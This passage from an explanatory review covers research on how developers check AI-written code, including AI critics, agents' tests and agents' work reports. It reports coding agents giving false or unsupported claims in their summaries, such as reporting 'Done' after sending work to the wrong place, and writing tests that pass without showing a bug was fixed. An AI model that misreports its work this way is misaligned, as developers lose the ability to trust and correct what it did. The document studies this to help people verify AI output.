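OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't about code. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT found fault, contractors who read the critique agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got such a low rating. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour because the 24% covers only answers it criticised, and some critiques may have persuaded contractors of problems that weren't there.

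An AI review can also narrow what developers look at. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment where 29 developers reviewed code, in some cases starting from a review by ChatGPT. According to a summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), the AI review led developers to focus on the places it mentioned and overlook problems elsewhere.

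This is compatible with the results for CriticGPT. Contractors commonly kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. If the critic finds more problems than the person would alone, the joint review can improve even though the person searches less. With a weaker critic, the review could get worse.

Asking a second model to review code doesn't remove the need for human judgement, because someone has to check the second model's output too, as Glassman and colleagues point out. The second model may also be missing the same information as the first. For *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), researchers planted one bug in each of five functions. Claude found every familiar bug, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. But when the bugs broke rules specific to a field and Claude had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. In all five reviews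 of one function, Claude missed that it used the wrong interpolation method, raised an unrelated point about sorting, and declared the code correct.

Four models from three families produced the same range. A different model can catch a different mistake, but it can't account for a company's financial year starting in April unless someone supplies that fact. A student quoted in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) tried to verify one model's answer by asking another, which "kept giving similar answers".

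In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that code grew more in length and complexity after developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than after they adopted suggestions from people.

### Test results and reports from agents

A coding agent usually presents its work with a summary and passing tests, which can make developers too confident in the code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each used an agent on six tasks. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two visibly failed the checks provided, and two passed the checks but had a hidden fault. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

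Participants fixed the hidden fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults. But they also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the fault (62% against 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think.

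Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The groups are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Passing tests may not be evidence that an agent has fixed a bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a date function that mishandles regional formats. An agent changes the function and tests that it returns text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the change.

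Xu and Wu reran agents' tests on the original, buggy code to measure how often a passing check gives no evidence that the agent fixed the bug. This was true of 46% of the passing checks they could compare. When agents received no feedback about their tests, 24% of runs ended with no better evidence than such checks. Telling the agent that its test also passed on the old code reduced this share by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to check its evidence. This feedback improved the evidence but didn't detectably change how many bugs the agent fixed.

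Developers also need to check the agent's written report of its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from the SWE-chat sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged.

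A second model can catch many of these claims if it is given the records and told what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the agent's log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They compared this with FaithDetector, which uses a list of common discrepancies, such as results that belong to a different version of the code.

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged | Faithful claims flagged |
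|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 60% | 4% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2% |

FaithDetector caught more false claims and raised fewer false alarms. But the researchers scored it against their own labels and didn't test whether it changes what developers accept.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an agent's work made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suggest that rows of green checkmarks may have contributed, since some were incorrect. Reading the code changes directly avoids this problem, and the developers observed in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) preferred reading diffs to reading the agent's explanations.

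### Checking one suggestion

The findings above suggest a sequence for checking a single suggestion, although the experiments tested its parts separately and no participant followed all of it. The full sequence would be excessive for a one-line completion that the developer was about to type anyway. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) similarly argues that tests create more work than many requests justify. The broken word-count function from the first section, which prints the fifth most common word instead of the fourth, is a good candidate for the full sequence because it looks right.

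1. The developer writes down an input and the expected result before reading the code. In the earlier example text, "d" is the fourth most common word, so the function should print "d". Fakhoury and colleagues' participants judged code much better after considering examples like this. Doing it first also helps. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to work on the problem before seeing it, though this takes more effort. Xu and Wu cite a study in which tests generated after seeing faulty code caught fewer faults than tests generated independently.

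2. They run the code on that input. The function prints "e", so something is wrong, and a live display would show the ranked list with "d" one place before the chosen word. If the suggestion is meant to fix a bug, the developer should also run the test on the old code, where it ought to fail. Otherwise, as Xu and Wu found with agents, a pass may say nothing about the bug.

3. They try an edge case, taken from the task and not from the code or its comments. Ties caught out three of Ferdowsi and colleagues' participants, and the hidden faults in *Looks Fine to Me* got past the basic checks. Here, a text with only three different words makes the function crash. So does `f`, the version that was otherwise correct. A second model's review probably fits best after this step, because reading it earlier might narrow the developer's search.

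4. They decide what to do. If both results are right, they can accept the code. If the fault is small and they understand it, as with changing the 4 to a 3, they can edit it. If the check reveals something the request left out, such as what to print when there is no fourth word, they should re-prompt with that detail, because even automatic prompt improvement can only guess at it. Regenerating makes sense if the request was complete, the code is too far off to repair, and another attempt is likely enough to work to be worth the time. After an edit or a new attempt, they should run both inputs again, since the developers who worked with GPT-5.1 found that it sometimes brought back old mistakes.
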